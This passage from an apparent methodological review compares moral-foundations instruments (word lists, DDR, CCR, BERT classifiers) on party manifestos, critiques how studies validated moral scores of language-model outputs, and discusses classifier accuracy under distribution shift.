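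For most pairs of instruments, the average tau was so close to zero that Stecker and Hopp see no connection. The clear exception was the MFD and MFD 2.0, which share 281 words. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this is nearly half of the MFD, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. The eMFD also counts words, but about 90% of its words are in neither of the other lists, and its scores were unrelated to theirs. The tau values are averages over the foundations and could hide moderate agreement on one of them.

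| Instrument | Correlations among its own categories | Agreement with other instruments | Original-language scores against English scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | Close to zero | With MFD 2.0 only | From 0 to just above 0.5 |
| MFD 2.0 | Close to zero | With the MFD only | Not tested |
| eMFD | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices | Slight, with CCR | No translation available |
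| DDR | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 | None | Mostly above 0.6 |
| CCR | 0.2 to 0.8 | Slight, with the eMFD and MoralBERT | Mostly around 0.6 |
| MoralBERT | −0.5 to 0.5 | Slight, with CCR | English only |

The first column of results concerns discriminant validity. Any two of DDR's categories correlate with a tau of 0.6 to 0.9, which means they put 80% to 95% of manifesto pairs in the same order, even though foundations such as care and authority are supposed to be different concerns. Some correlation is reasonable, since a party that moralises a lot will probably do so about several things. But with correlations this high, DDR can do little to tell one foundation from another.

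This weakness affects how to read other DDR findings. Wang and Inbar used DDR to score 687,360 tweets by members of Congress. Democrats scored higher than Republicans on all ten virtues and vices, by between 0.19 and 0.39 standard deviations. Democrats may have used more of every kind of moral language in those years, when they lost the presidency to Trump. But if the ten scores largely measure one thing, a single difference in tone or subject could produce all ten results.

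The correlations within the MFD are near zero, which looks better but doesn't establish that the MFD separates the foundations well. Most sentences contain none of its words, and scores that consist largely of chance matches would also be uncorrelated. MoralBERT's virtues and vices don't separate consistently, and Stecker and Hopp describe the relationships between its foundations as unsystematic.

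The last column comes from a second test, in which Stecker and Hopp scored each manifesto in its original language with a translated instrument and compared the result with the score of the English version. The MFD did worst, and its German version did especially badly on authority and sanctity. They say in their discussion that DDR did worst, but the correlations they report don't support that. A poor match may occur because the dictionary's translators chose bad equivalents, because the translated manifestos contain errors, or because the local version picks up moral nuances that the English one misses.

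CCR's scores were the most stable across languages. Its virtue scores, which come from questionnaire items, were more stable than its vice scores, which come from short descriptions of wrongdoing. Stability is useful when comparing countries, but it doesn't guarantee that an instrument can distinguish the foundations, since DDR was also fairly stable and could barely do so.

### One question, several answers

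To test whether instruments that rank texts differently still lead researchers to the same broad conclusions, Stecker and Hopp repeated a 2022 study by Bos and Minihold, which asked whether a party's ideology predicts the moral language in its manifesto. The measure of ideology was experts' ratings of parties on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. These ratings were available for only 92 of the manifestos. For each instrument, Stecker and Hopp ran a separate regression for each virtue and vice, controlling for the year and whether the party was in government, and allowing for differences between countries where the data permitted.

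A researcher using the eMFD or DDR would mostly conclude that ideology makes no difference. With the MFD, ideology predicted three of the five virtues. CCR showed positive relationships for two virtues and one vice, and MoralBERT showed relationships for a few foundations. More traditional parties used less fairness language when measured with the word lists, as Moral Foundations Theory would predict, but more when measured with CCR.

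The reversals are much stronger evidence of a problem than the missing effects. With only 92 manifestos, two instruments can easily give similar estimates of which only one is significant. Six instruments with ten categories each also make up to 60 regressions, so about three would be significant by chance if ideology had no effect. But when two instruments give significant effects in opposite directions on the same manifestos, they can't both be measuring the same relationship correctly.

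Stecker and Hopp are also puzzled that the MFD showed effects in the same direction for the virtue and the vice of fairness, and likewise for loyalty. But a party that cares about fairness may both praise equal treatment and condemn cheating, which would raise both scores.

The exercise doesn't show that Bos and Minihold's result was wrong. They studied only German and Dutch manifestos, classified individual sentences as moral or not, and controlled for how positive each sentence was. Stecker and Hopp changed all three of these choices. Their comparison between instruments is still fair, because they applied each instrument to the same manifestos and used the same kind of regression.

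The conclusions also changed with language. When Stecker and Hopp scored the original texts with translated versions of the MFD, one pole of care rose with traditionalism in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and fell in English-speaking ones. CCR suggested a rise in Dutch-speaking countries and a fall in Spanish-speaking ones. Politics may really differ between these countries, so this is weaker evidence against the instruments than the results on the English texts.

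### Which instrument is right?

Low agreement limits how good the instruments can be as a group. Suppose that two of them correlate with the true amount of care in a text at r₁ and r₂. Their correlation with each other, r₁₂, then has a minimum:

r₁₂ ≥ r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlate with the truth at 0.9, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. When several instruments are completely uncorrelated with one another, the limit is stricter:

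r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ² ≤ 1

Four equally good instruments could then correlate with the truth at no more than 0.5 each. If one reached 0.9, the other three could average only about 0.25. These formulas apply to Pearson correlations and carry over only roughly to Kendall's tau. Still, they show that if six instruments barely agree, one could be excellent or all could be poor, but they can't all be good measures of the same thing.

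The instruments could plausibly disagree because they measure different things. MFD scores rise when moral words are frequent and eMFD scores when they are strong, so a manifesto with a few intense passages could rank low on the MFD and high on the eMFD. Both scores might then be correct, but researchers could no longer call both "care" or treat a finding from one instrument as confirmation of a finding from another.

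Stecker and Hopp had no human labels for the moral foundations, so they couldn't say which instrument is closest to what readers perceive. As a partial substitute, they had the Manifesto Project's codes, in which human coders mark statements about "traditional morality". CCR matched those codes best by a wide margin, but traditional morality is only one part of a manifesto's moral content, and an instrument could detect it well and still fail to detect care or fairness.

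Rehbein and colleagues supply some of the missing labels for 18 short texts that six German parties wrote about migration, culture and the media for the 2021 federal election. Two trained coders marked every passage that presented something as moral or immoral, and four annotators assigned the passages to moral foundations. Scores based on one coder's passages correlated with scores based on the other's at between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on the foundation. These correlations are high, but using the same annotators' foundation labels for both sets of passages probably raised them.

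None of the five dictionaries matched the coders' judgments on all four foundations that Rehbein and colleagues could test. The best, the English part of a dictionary made for political texts, matched them on all but authority. Even the MFD and MFD 2.0 correlated significantly with each other only on fairness and loyalty. When Rehbein and colleagues divided the counts by the number of moral words instead of the length of the text, almost all the significant correlations disappeared.

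With 18 texts, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study may have missed weak relationships between some of the dictionaries and the coders' scores. The examples are stronger evidence against the dictionaries than the statistics are. The MFD gave the Green Party high scores for authority because of words such as "legal" and "position", as in a sentence saying that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty. The coders found no appeals to sanctity in any of the texts, but the MFD scored a passage about sick pay for artists as containing them because "sickness" is on its list.

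The dictionaries also missed a lot of moral content. Only about a fifth of the passages named a value such as freedom or justice, and most described an action or a goal in ordinary language. The coders counted a call for family reunification as care, for example, but it contains no obvious care word. The dictionaries couldn't separate a speaker's own values from those of others. When a Christian Democrat remarked that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets", a word count would attribute the concern for fairness to the speaker.

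This study is good evidence that word lists work poorly on German manifestos. But Rehbein and colleagues did not test DDR, CCR or MoralBERT, so their results can't show which, if any, of the newer methods in Stecker and Hopp's comparison is right.

### Are manifestos a fair test?

Instruments such as the eMFD and MoralBERT were built from news or social media posts, not manifestos. Stecker and Hopp acknowledge that manifestos are unusually formal and that other political texts might give different results. They also used DDR with word vectors learned from Wikipedia, and DDR's creators had found that such vectors worked worse than ones learned from news.

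The instruments seem to agree better on familiar kinds of text. On the news articles held back to test the eMFD, its scores correlated with those of MFD 2.0 at between 0.16 and 0.62 for matching categories. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the Pearson correlation used there, but the difference is too small to explain a drop to zero. DDR also did well in Wang and Inbar's own check on congressional tweets, with an average F1 of 0.865 against human ratings. They used vectors learned from Google News and kept the seed words for virtues and vices separate. Nguyen and colleagues, whose DDR scores were little better than chance, used Twitter vectors and mixed the two kinds of seed words. DDR may therefore work well in some setups, but readers can't tell from the method's name whether a particular study used one of them.

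The instruments also disagree on texts other than manifestos. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of more than 100,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, replacing MFD 2.0 with Mformer. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent with MFD 2.0, but only loyalty was with Mformer. Both instruments detected care in the top-rated replies, but MFD 2.0 also detected sanctity, while Mformer also detected loyalty. The results differed for most of the 47 topics.

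Mformer's results are more believable here because it was trained on Reddit comments and matches human labels better. But both sets of results were plausible descriptions of what people argue about in a marriage, and a reader who saw only those from MFD 2.0 would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

Part of the disagreement on manifestos can therefore reasonably be explained by the instruments having been built for other kinds of text, such as news or tweets. Most of them weren't built for chatbot replies either, which is a reason to test them on chatbot replies before trusting their scores.

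## How have studies scored model outputs, and what did they validate?

Since at least 2022, researchers have used moral lexicons and classifiers to score model-written text. Some wanted to know whether a model can argue like a liberal or a conservative, and others whether a model changes the moral content of a text when it edits it. The most direct way to validate these tools is to have people label the moral concerns in some of the outputs and compare those labels with the scores. None of the seven studies discussed here did this, though one came fairly close. The others relied on tests on human writing or on indirect evidence, or had no validation.

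Nearly all the models they scored date from 2024 or earlier. The findings describe those models, and current ones may write quite differently.

### Shares of moral words

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested whether language models reproduce the moral differences between American liberals and conservatives. Simmons took 3,000 short scenarios from two datasets of everyday moral situations. Each prompt gave a scenario, assigned the model a liberal or conservative identity, and asked for moral arguments that the action was right or that it was wrong. The two identities and two stances made 12,000 prompts per model. The main test covered Meta's OPT-30B and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Each completion stopped after about 50 words.

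Simmons scored the completions with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD, merging virtues and vices. He then turned each score into a share of the total:

share(f) = w(f) / Σ w(f′)

Here w(f) is the completion's raw score for foundation f, and the sum runs over all five foundations. For the MFD and MFD 2.0, the raw score is the number of matching words. For the eMFD, it is the sum of the words' weights.

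Dividing by the total number of matching words stops long completions from scoring higher just because they are long, but it also discards how much moral language they contain. Suppose the only matching word in a completion is "hurt", in the phrase "could hurt someone". Its care share is 1/1, or 100%. A completion that condemns cruelty with ten care words and has no other matches also gets 100%. If the first completion added the authority word "respect", its care share would drop to 50%, although it would express no less concern about harm. A completion with no matching words gives 0/0, and Simmons states no rule for that case.

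For each scenario and stance, he subtracted the conservative version's share from the liberal version's, and averaged the differences. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the liberal prompt will raise care and fairness and lower loyalty, authority and sanctity. Of the 60 average differences (four models, five foundations and three dictionaries), only 11 went against the prediction, each by less than one percentage point.

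The pattern is fairly consistent, but it amounts to far fewer than 60 independent tests, because the three dictionaries scored the same completions and the five shares always add up to 100%. The five differences for any model and dictionary must therefore add up to zero. If the liberal prompt made a model use more care words and changed nothing else, the shares of loyalty, authority and sanctity would fall automatically, and all three drops would count as successful predictions.

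The differences can also be small. With MFD 2.0, the liberal prompt lowered sanctity's share by one or two percentage points. In a completion with four matching words, replacing one with a word from another foundation changes a foundation's share by 25 points, so one such replacement in every 25 completions would be enough to produce an average difference of one point.

Simmons also tried five ways of phrasing the prompt. Care and authority moved in the predicted direction with every phrasing and every dictionary, which makes those two results the most believable. The loyalty result depended on the dictionary. With the MFD, the liberal prompt raised loyalty in all five phrasings, while with the eMFD it lowered loyalty or left it unchanged. The choice of instrument could also reverse a result in Stecker and Hopp's work on party manifestos.

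Simmons cites two studies as evidence that the dictionaries agree with human labels. The first introduced the MFD in 2009 and tested it on sermons, and the second compared bots' and humans' moral rhetoric in 2020. Both predate the completions he scored, so neither could test the dictionaries on them. He acknowledges that word lists miss subtle moral expressions and suggests adding human evaluation.

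One of his experiments provides some indirect validation. He selected 1,300 descriptions of actions, 260 for each foundation, that annotators had unanimously linked to that foundation alone, and had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, explain why the actions were right or wrong. For all five foundations, the relevant share was higher on the matching actions than on average. Simmons presents this as a finding about the model, but it is also evidence that the dictionaries detect something real in the model's text, though that may just be the topic. A prompt about hurting a friend will probably lead to a completion that repeats the word "hurt", whatever moral concern a reader would find in the argument.

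He also compared the same model with people, using 170 situations for which people had written at least four short moral rules each. The model's shares were further from the human average than individual people's were. However, the comparison was tilted against the model, because each person's own rule was part of the average and pulled it closer. Suppose there are four rules per situation, and a fifth person from the same population writes another. That person's typical distance from the average of the first four would be larger than theirs by a factor of

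√((1 + 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)) ≈ 1.29

So a model that wrote exactly like a person would still have looked about 29% further from the consensus. The difference in length also affects the comparison, because a one-sentence rule with a single matching word gets a share of 100%, while a 50-word completion usually has more of a mixture.

A much larger study also reports shares of moral words, but gives even less evidence that its instrument is valid. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 write attacks on 972 press releases from ten US government agencies and laboratories, mostly in defence. For each release, each model wrote a long statement and a social media post using each of 23 persuasion techniques, for a total of 134,136 texts.

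Kao and colleagues counted the virtue words for each foundation. Care had the largest average share for GPT-4 (0.32) and Gemma 2 (0.42), while loyalty had a slightly larger share than care for Llama 3.1 (0.32 against 0.31). They interpret these shares as the moral appeals each model uses to persuade.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The texts are attacks, but the count leaves out vice words, so if a text said an agency had harmed and betrayed its own staff, neither "harmed" nor "betrayed" would count. The paper cited for the dictionary describes a different one, for self-transcendent emotions, so readers can't be sure which words were counted. If the study used the original MFD, whose care list includes stems that match "defense" and "security", a model could raise its care share just by naming the Department of Defense. Kao and colleagues also don't report scores for the original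 press releases, which would have shown how much of the result came from the subject matter.

If the word list works, texts that use the persuasion technique "flag waving" should score high on loyalty, because the technique appeals to pride in a group. In GPT-4's texts, its loyalty share was 0.23, below the average of 0.26 for all techniques. Its care share was 0.38, the highest of any technique. Kao and colleagues explain these scores by saying that flag waving creates a shared sense of unity and concern. It seems at least as likely that the word list wasn't measuring loyalty or care very well.

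### Comparisons with people

Other studies compare models with people directly. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked whether models write about politics in the same emotional and moral tone as liberals or conservatives. They had 36 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, write tweets on dozens of topics related to COVID-19 and abortion. Each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic. The human tweets came from two collections with millions of posts, and the researchers estimated each user's politics from the news sites the user linked to.

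To measure moral content, they used DAMF, a classifier based on BERT. They compared the distribution of its scores across the moral categories in the model's tweets, D̂(t), with the distribution in a human group's tweets, D(t), for each topic t. Alignment is

S = (1/n) × Σ (1 − JSD(D̂(t), D(t)))

where n is the number of topics and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, if people's scores were split evenly between two categories and a model's were split 90 to 10, the distance would be about 0.38 and the alignment 0.62.

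Nearly all the models were less similar to either political group than the two groups were to each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed more care and loyalty than people did, and less harm and subversion. He et al. focus on emotions in the main text and report similar patterns for moral content in an appendix.

Their evidence for DAMF is an F1 score of 0.71 on human tweets about COVID-19. They did not have anyone label the models' tweets. They concede that the classifier makes mistakes, but argue that the comparison reduces the problem because "the same classifier is applied consistently across both corpora". This argument works only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both corpora, so it assumes measurement invariance.

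DAMF's training data included human tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, the same subjects as the study's collections. He and colleagues hope that the amount and variety of training data will limit the effects of distribution shift. But the human data probably helps DAMF more with human tweets than with the models' tweets, which is a reason to expect unequal mistakes.

This problem especially affects their main comparison. The distance between liberals and conservatives is based only on human tweets, while the distance between a model and either group is based on both model-written and human tweets. If DAMF scores the two sources differently even when their moral content is the same, only the second distance grows. The finding that models are further from both groups than the groups are from each other could therefore come partly from the classifier. The conclusion that the models leaned liberal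 on COVID-19 is safer, because it comes from comparing the same model-written tweets with two sets of human tweets.

He and colleagues write that they averaged the classifier's confidence over the tweets that express a given foundation. If this description is literal, the score does not depend on how many tweets express it. A model that mentioned harm in one tweet in a hundred, but in very plain terms, would score as high on harm as one that did so in every tweet.

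Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, compared model-written text with survey answers rather than with human-written text. They had text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, answer interview questions as people of various ages, nationalities and sexes, such as a 30-year-old Nigerian woman. They used 188 such descriptions and ran each of six questions 50 times per description, which produced 56,400 responses. Their main comparison used only the 4,800 responses that answered one broad question about the person's fundamental beliefs and came from descriptions specifying age, nationality and sex.

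The Recognizing Value Resonance (RVR) model, a version of RoBERTa, compares a response with a statement such as "God is very important in my life". It returns 1 if the response agrees with the statement, −1 if they conflict and 0 if neither applies. The statements came from five items in the long-running international World Values Survey and covered God, child-rearing, abortion, national pride and authority. A weighted sum of the results places each response on a scale from traditional to secular.

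The wording of the statements can strongly affect this score. The answer "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with both the statement above and its opposite, "God is irrelevant to my life". The item about God has a weight of 0.7, so this answer moves the score 0.7 towards secular if only the first statement is used, and 0.7 towards traditional if only the second is used. Benkler and colleagues sensibly used both statements at half weight, so that the two conflicts cancel out. But they also infer that the combined score is more accurate because it varies less, which doesn't follow. Averaging two scores with opposite errors reduces their spread whether or not the result is accurate.

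The model's answers were mostly more traditional than those of real respondents, with the largest gaps in secular countries such as Japan and the Czech Republic. The scores explained 80% of the variation in survey results between groups of different age and sex in the United States, but only 1% in Nigeria.

The American result is some evidence that the RVR model can detect values in model-written text, since a useless instrument would be unlikely to match the survey so well. In the Nigerian case, the language model may have imitated Nigerians badly, or the RVR model may have scored its answers incorrectly. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which, and Benkler and colleagues report no human labels for them. They introduced the RVR model in an earlier study of folktales.

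The survey scores also came from a different kind of measurement. Respondents answered the five questions directly, while the language model answered a broad question and could leave out abortion or authority. An answer that doesn't mention abortion gets a 0 on that item, so the language model's scores could bunch together even if it imitated people perfectly. Benkler and colleagues found that its scores were more concentrated than the survey's and took this as a sign that it fails to capture the full range of human values. It would have been fairer to compare its scores with those the RVR model gives to people's written answers to the same broad question.

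### Texts that models revise or continue

Comparing a model's edit with the original text seems to avoid many of these problems, because both versions have the same subject. In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) had 12 models revise, rewrite or continue human texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. They used small open models obtained at the end of 2024, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Four were "abliterated", meaning that their tendency to refuse requests had been disabled.

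To choose an instrument, Greco and colleagues tested four candidates on 80,700 texts that human annotators had labelled with at least one moral foundation. They counted a foundation as present if its score passed 0.5. ME2-BERT matched the human labels exactly on 10,490 texts, or 13%. MoralBERT did slightly better with 10,767, but its training data included two of the five datasets the texts came from. DDR matched 4,727 texts and MoralStrength 1,199. Greco and colleagues chose ME2-BERT, partly because it is designed to work on unfamiliar kinds of text.

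They then kept only the 10,490 texts on which ME2-BERT's labels matched the annotators' exactly, and added the same number of texts that both had labeled non-moral. They argue that this selection preserves the alignment with human judgment, but it does so only for the original texts. A rewrite changes the wording, and the new wording could easily resemble the 87% of texts with moral labels on which ME2-BERT failed to match the annotators.

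The selection can even make moral content appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 texts all express care, and ME2-BERT detects care in any given wording 60% of the time, depending on incidental word choices. The researcher keeps the 600 texts in which it detected care, and someone paraphrases them without changing their meaning. If the errors on the two wordings are independent, ME2-BERT will detect care in only about 360 of the paraphrases, an apparent drop of 40% even though all 600 still express care.

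The opposite happens with absent foundations. The selection keeps only originals without false alarms, so a paraphrase can add false alarms but can't remove any. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. In practice, errors on two versions of a text are probably related, which would make the effect smaller than in this example, but it would still lower the scores of present foundations and raise those of absent ones.

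Greco and colleagues measured two kinds of change. Their "h-shift" is the share of the ten possible pairs of foundations whose order changes, so a value of 0.1 means that one pair has swapped places. Their "v-shift" measures changes in the scores themselves. It first transforms each score x:

φ(x) = x + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

The v-shift is the average of φ(after) − φ(before) over the five foundations. The added term rises steeply around 0.5, where the classifier is least certain and its label changes, so score changes in that range get the most weight. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 increases φ by 0.222 (from 0.639 to 0.861), about twice the increase of 0.115 (from 0.109 to 0.224) for a rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

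When the models simply revised or rewrote a text, the average v-shift was between −0.03 and 0.05 and the h-shift was between about 0.08 and 0.25, so the order of the foundations changed more than the overall level. Regression to the mean could contribute to this pattern. If the foundations that were present fell and the others rose, the changes would partly cancel out in the average but still alter the order.

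When the models continued a text, the average v-shift was between 0.22 and 0.45. A change from 0 to 1 in one foundation, with the other four unchanged, would give a v-shift of 0.30. Greco and colleagues conclude that models tend to emphasise the main moral concern and most of the others too.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise, since the same selection left the average almost unchanged for rewrites. But selection could matter more for a continuation, which is new text with fewer of the original's incidental words. There were also no human continuations for comparison. People who continue an angry tweet might add as much moral content as the models did, or ME2-BERT might give higher scores to continuations of any kind.

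In another experiment, Greco and colleagues told the models to revise texts to strengthen or weaken a particular foundation. The scores rose for all 12 models when they strengthened it and fell for ten when they weakened it. This is the best evidence that ME2-BERT works on these outputs, since it suggests that the scores respond to deliberate changes in moral content, or at least to the vocabulary that models use to make them.

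When the models continued the texts, however, ten of the 12 produced continuations with higher scores than the originals, even when instructed to weaken the foundation. The models may have ignored the instruction, or ME2-BERT may have responded to something other than moral content. People could have settled this by reading a sample of the continuations, but neither the paper nor its appendices report any human labels for the outputs.

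The appendices report agreement between the scoring methods on the selected originals. Agreement between ME2-BERT and MoralBERT was moderate to fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 to 0.67. This is weaker support than it seems, because ME2-BERT appears to have been trained on labels that MoralBERT produced. Agreement between ME2-BERT and MoralStrength was close to zero. Greco and colleagues also repeated some of the tasks with GPT-4o and found broadly similar behaviour, but GPT-4o only generated text in that test, and ME2-BERT still scored it.

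Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested AI rewrites against the original writers' answers to a questionnaire about their moral values. The study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, included 3,641 texts by these writers, which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished. The researchers trained classifiers on the originals to predict the writers' moral values, then applied the classifiers to the rewrites.

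The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.640 on the originals and 0.578 on the rewrites, compared with 0.521 for random guessing. Rewriting removed about half of their advantage over guessing. The classifiers also predicted strong moral concerns more often from the rewrites than from the originals, although the writers and their questionnaire answers were the same. Yet the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, as scored by an automatic measure.

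Rewriting also weakened some links between word counts and the writers' values. In the original texts, the use of care words was related to how much the writers valued loyalty, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant in the rewritten texts. The link between loyalty and words about family remained.

This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an instrument trained on human writing can lose accuracy on model-edited text. But Sourati and colleagues used the writers' own values as the standard, and these may differ from the moral concerns that readers perceive. If a model adds moral language to a mild complaint, a classifier could correctly detect that language and still give a wrong estimate of the original writer's values.

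### Checks by human readers

Of the seven studies, only the one by Jung and colleagues reports checking its scores against the judgments of people who had read the models' outputs. Two of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen answers, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs 88% of the time. The team chose GPT-4o as the judge because it wasn't one of the models being evaluated, so it couldn't favour its own answers.

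With only 100 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 80% and 93%. There were only about eight answers from each of the 13 models, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o judged some models' answers less accurately than others. The researchers labelled only whether an answer supported a particular action, not which moral concerns it expressed.

The table lists each study's evidence for its instrument. Readers could ask for the same kind of evidence behind other results, such as one that Zangari and colleagues cite from Carrasco-Farré (2024), who found that a model's arguments contained more moral language than people's.

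| Study | Instrument | Test on human writing | Indirect test on outputs | Human labels on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD | Cites earlier studies | Shares rose for actions linked to the same foundation | None |
| Benkler and colleagues | RVR model | Cites earlier work on folktales | Comparison with survey results, with a good match in some countries | None |
| He and colleagues | DAMF | F1 of 0.71 on COVID-19 tweets | None | None |
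| Greco and colleagues | ME2-BERT | Perfect match on 13% of texts with moral labels | Instructions to strengthen or weaken a foundation, with mixed results | None |
| Kao and colleagues | List of virtue words, source unclear | None | None | None |
| Sourati and colleagues | Classifiers trained on the originals; word lists | F1 of 0.640 for writers' moral values | Same test on rewrites, with an F1 of 0.578 | None |
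| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4o as judge | Not applicable | None | 100 answers, labelled only for the action they supported |

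## Do classifiers trained on human writing stay accurate on model-written text?

Most studies that score the moral content of chatbot text rely on how well the instrument performed on human writing. Those results apply to chatbot text only if the instrument makes about the same mistakes on both kinds of text. Whether a classifier does depends on how the two kinds differ.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

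A classifier predicts the label readers would give a text, such as "care" or "no care". New texts can differ from its training data in their wording, in how common each moral foundation is, or in what readers take the same words to mean.

| What differs | In symbols | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | p(x) changes, p(y given x) doesn't | Tweets condemn cruelty in capital letters, while a chatbot condemns it in calm paragraphs |
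| Frequency of a foundation | p(y) changes, p(x given y) doesn't | Care appears in 25% of the tweets and 75% of the chatbot replies |
| Relation between wording and label | p(y given x) changes for reasons other than frequency | Readers find concern in a friend's "I'm here for you" but skim past it in a chatbot's reply |

A change only in how often moral content appears is the least harmful, because it affects precision and F1 but not sensitivity, specificity or AUC. New wording can change all of these, because the classifier wasn't trained on those phrases. More varied training examples may help with new wording, but if readers understand the same words differently in a chatbot's reply, adding human-written examples would reinforce the classifier's errors.

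The first two kinds also occur between human sources. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) compared the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) with tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of Congress and the news articles behind the eMFD. The pandemic tweets were mostly about care and harm, while the MFTC, which has many posts about protests, had far more about fairness.

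Small changes in wording could also greatly change a classifier's output. Annotators labelled both the tweets "Stay home stay safe" and "stay safe and stay home" as care. A BERT classifier detected no moral content in either. Another version, trained without the easiest examples, labelled the first as fairness and the second as cheating.

### From one kind of human writing to another

A classifier trained on one set of texts can do worse on another than a simple comparison of word vectors. When Guo and colleagues trained BERT on the pandemic tweets and tested it on the MFTC, its F1 was 0.20, averaged over the ten virtues and vices with more weight for common ones. DDR, the word-vector method, needs no labelled tweets and reached 0.38. BERT trained on the news articles scored 0.14 on the congressional tweets.

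To reduce these losses, Guo and colleagues built DAMF, the classifier that He and colleagues later used to compare models' tweets with people's. DAMF also trains on unlabelled text from the new source, learning to represent the old and new sources in similar ways, and gives more weight to rare categories. These changes raised the score of 0.14 to 0.33, but the score of 0.20 only to 0.26.

The extra weight leads to many false positives. After training on the pandemic tweets, DAMF found 97% of the congressional tweets that expressed authority, but only 12% of the tweets it flagged for authority expressed it. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 290 of the 370 test tweets. Without the weighting, the same model found only 19% of the authority tweets and none of the fairness tweets.

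A researcher could give DAMF unlabelled chatbot replies in the same way, but this could backfire if moral concerns are more common in one source than the other. Suppose 25% of the tweets and 75% of the replies express care. Making the two collections look alike overall would push many caring replies towards tweets that express no care.

A classifier can score well overall and still fail on particular foundations. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, trained classifiers on one part of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and tested them on the others. The classifier trained on comments about US politics had an overall F1 of 0.75 on comments about French politics, but only 0.45 for fairness, 0.23 for care, 0.06 for authority and 0.05 for purity (also called sanctity).

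The overall figure is high because about 80% of the comments on French politics had no moral label. A program that called every comment non-moral would score about 0.65 by the same measure. The classifier trained on comments about everyday morality also scored 0.65.

One remedy is to train the classifier further on the new kind of text. Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, tested this with BERT on the seven subjects of the MFTC. The classifier could transfer what it had learned to a new subject, but it could then lose accuracy on the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happened even with a small amount of new data. So fine-tuning a moral classifier on a few hundred labelled chatbot replies may make it less accurate on the human texts in the same comparison.

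Some apparent errors in these tests may be reasonable readings. In most of the misclassifications that Liscio and colleagues examined, at least one annotator agreed with the classifier.

*Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (Huang, Wormley and Cohen, 2022) reports a strong correlation, in tweets about seven social movements, between classification performance and shifts in moral content and language use. Chatbot advice differs from those tweets in both respects, so a classifier trained on them may be less accurate on the advice.

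These results don't show whether a word's moral meaning changes from one subject to another. Tomea, the method introduced in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), can help test this by measuring how much each word contributes to a classifier's prediction of a moral label and building a separate lexicon for each subject. A researcher could use it to see whether "safe" counts towards care in both tweets and chatbot replies. But Tomea describes what a classifier has learned, so people would still have to judge whether that is correct.

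Training on several sources at once seems to help. Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and it did well on two very different kinds of text without further training. It had an AUC of 0.95 for authority on 115 short descriptions of moral violations, written by psychologists, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for every foundation on 320 arguments from online debates.

Mformer was weaker on loyalty in the psychologists' descriptions, with an AUC of 0.75. The psychologists intended their description of a head cheerleader booing her own school's team as a violation of loyalty, but Mformer tends to label such cases as authority. Averaging the AUC over the foundations would hide this confusion.

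Nguyen and colleagues also tested Mformer on two collections of moral rules of thumb written by crowd workers. Its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.80 on rules about everyday situations, and between 0.65 and 0.75 on rules from the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC). The workers wrote the MIC rules in response to chatbot replies, but the text Mformer classified was still human writing. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that faulty labels explain much of the drop. For example, "People should temper honesty with compassion" appears in the everyday collection without a care label.

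Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a more pessimistic explanation in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They trained BERT on 7,500 examples from each of the same two collections, using either the rules or the situations behind them. It learned the training rules almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. The gap was far smaller when they trained it to tell positive from negative sentences. Simplifying the moral task to two categories and adding many more examples did not help on the everyday situations and helped little on the MIC.

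Liu and colleagues argue that texts under the same moral foundation may have little in common on the surface. Their examples of authority are "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". A classifier that relies on similarity to its training texts will struggle with a new text unless it was trained on a similar one. If they are right, classifiers could be inaccurate on chatbot text, which may resemble none of the training examples. But faulty labels would also keep accuracy on new examples low, no matter how many training examples the researchers added, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

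### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

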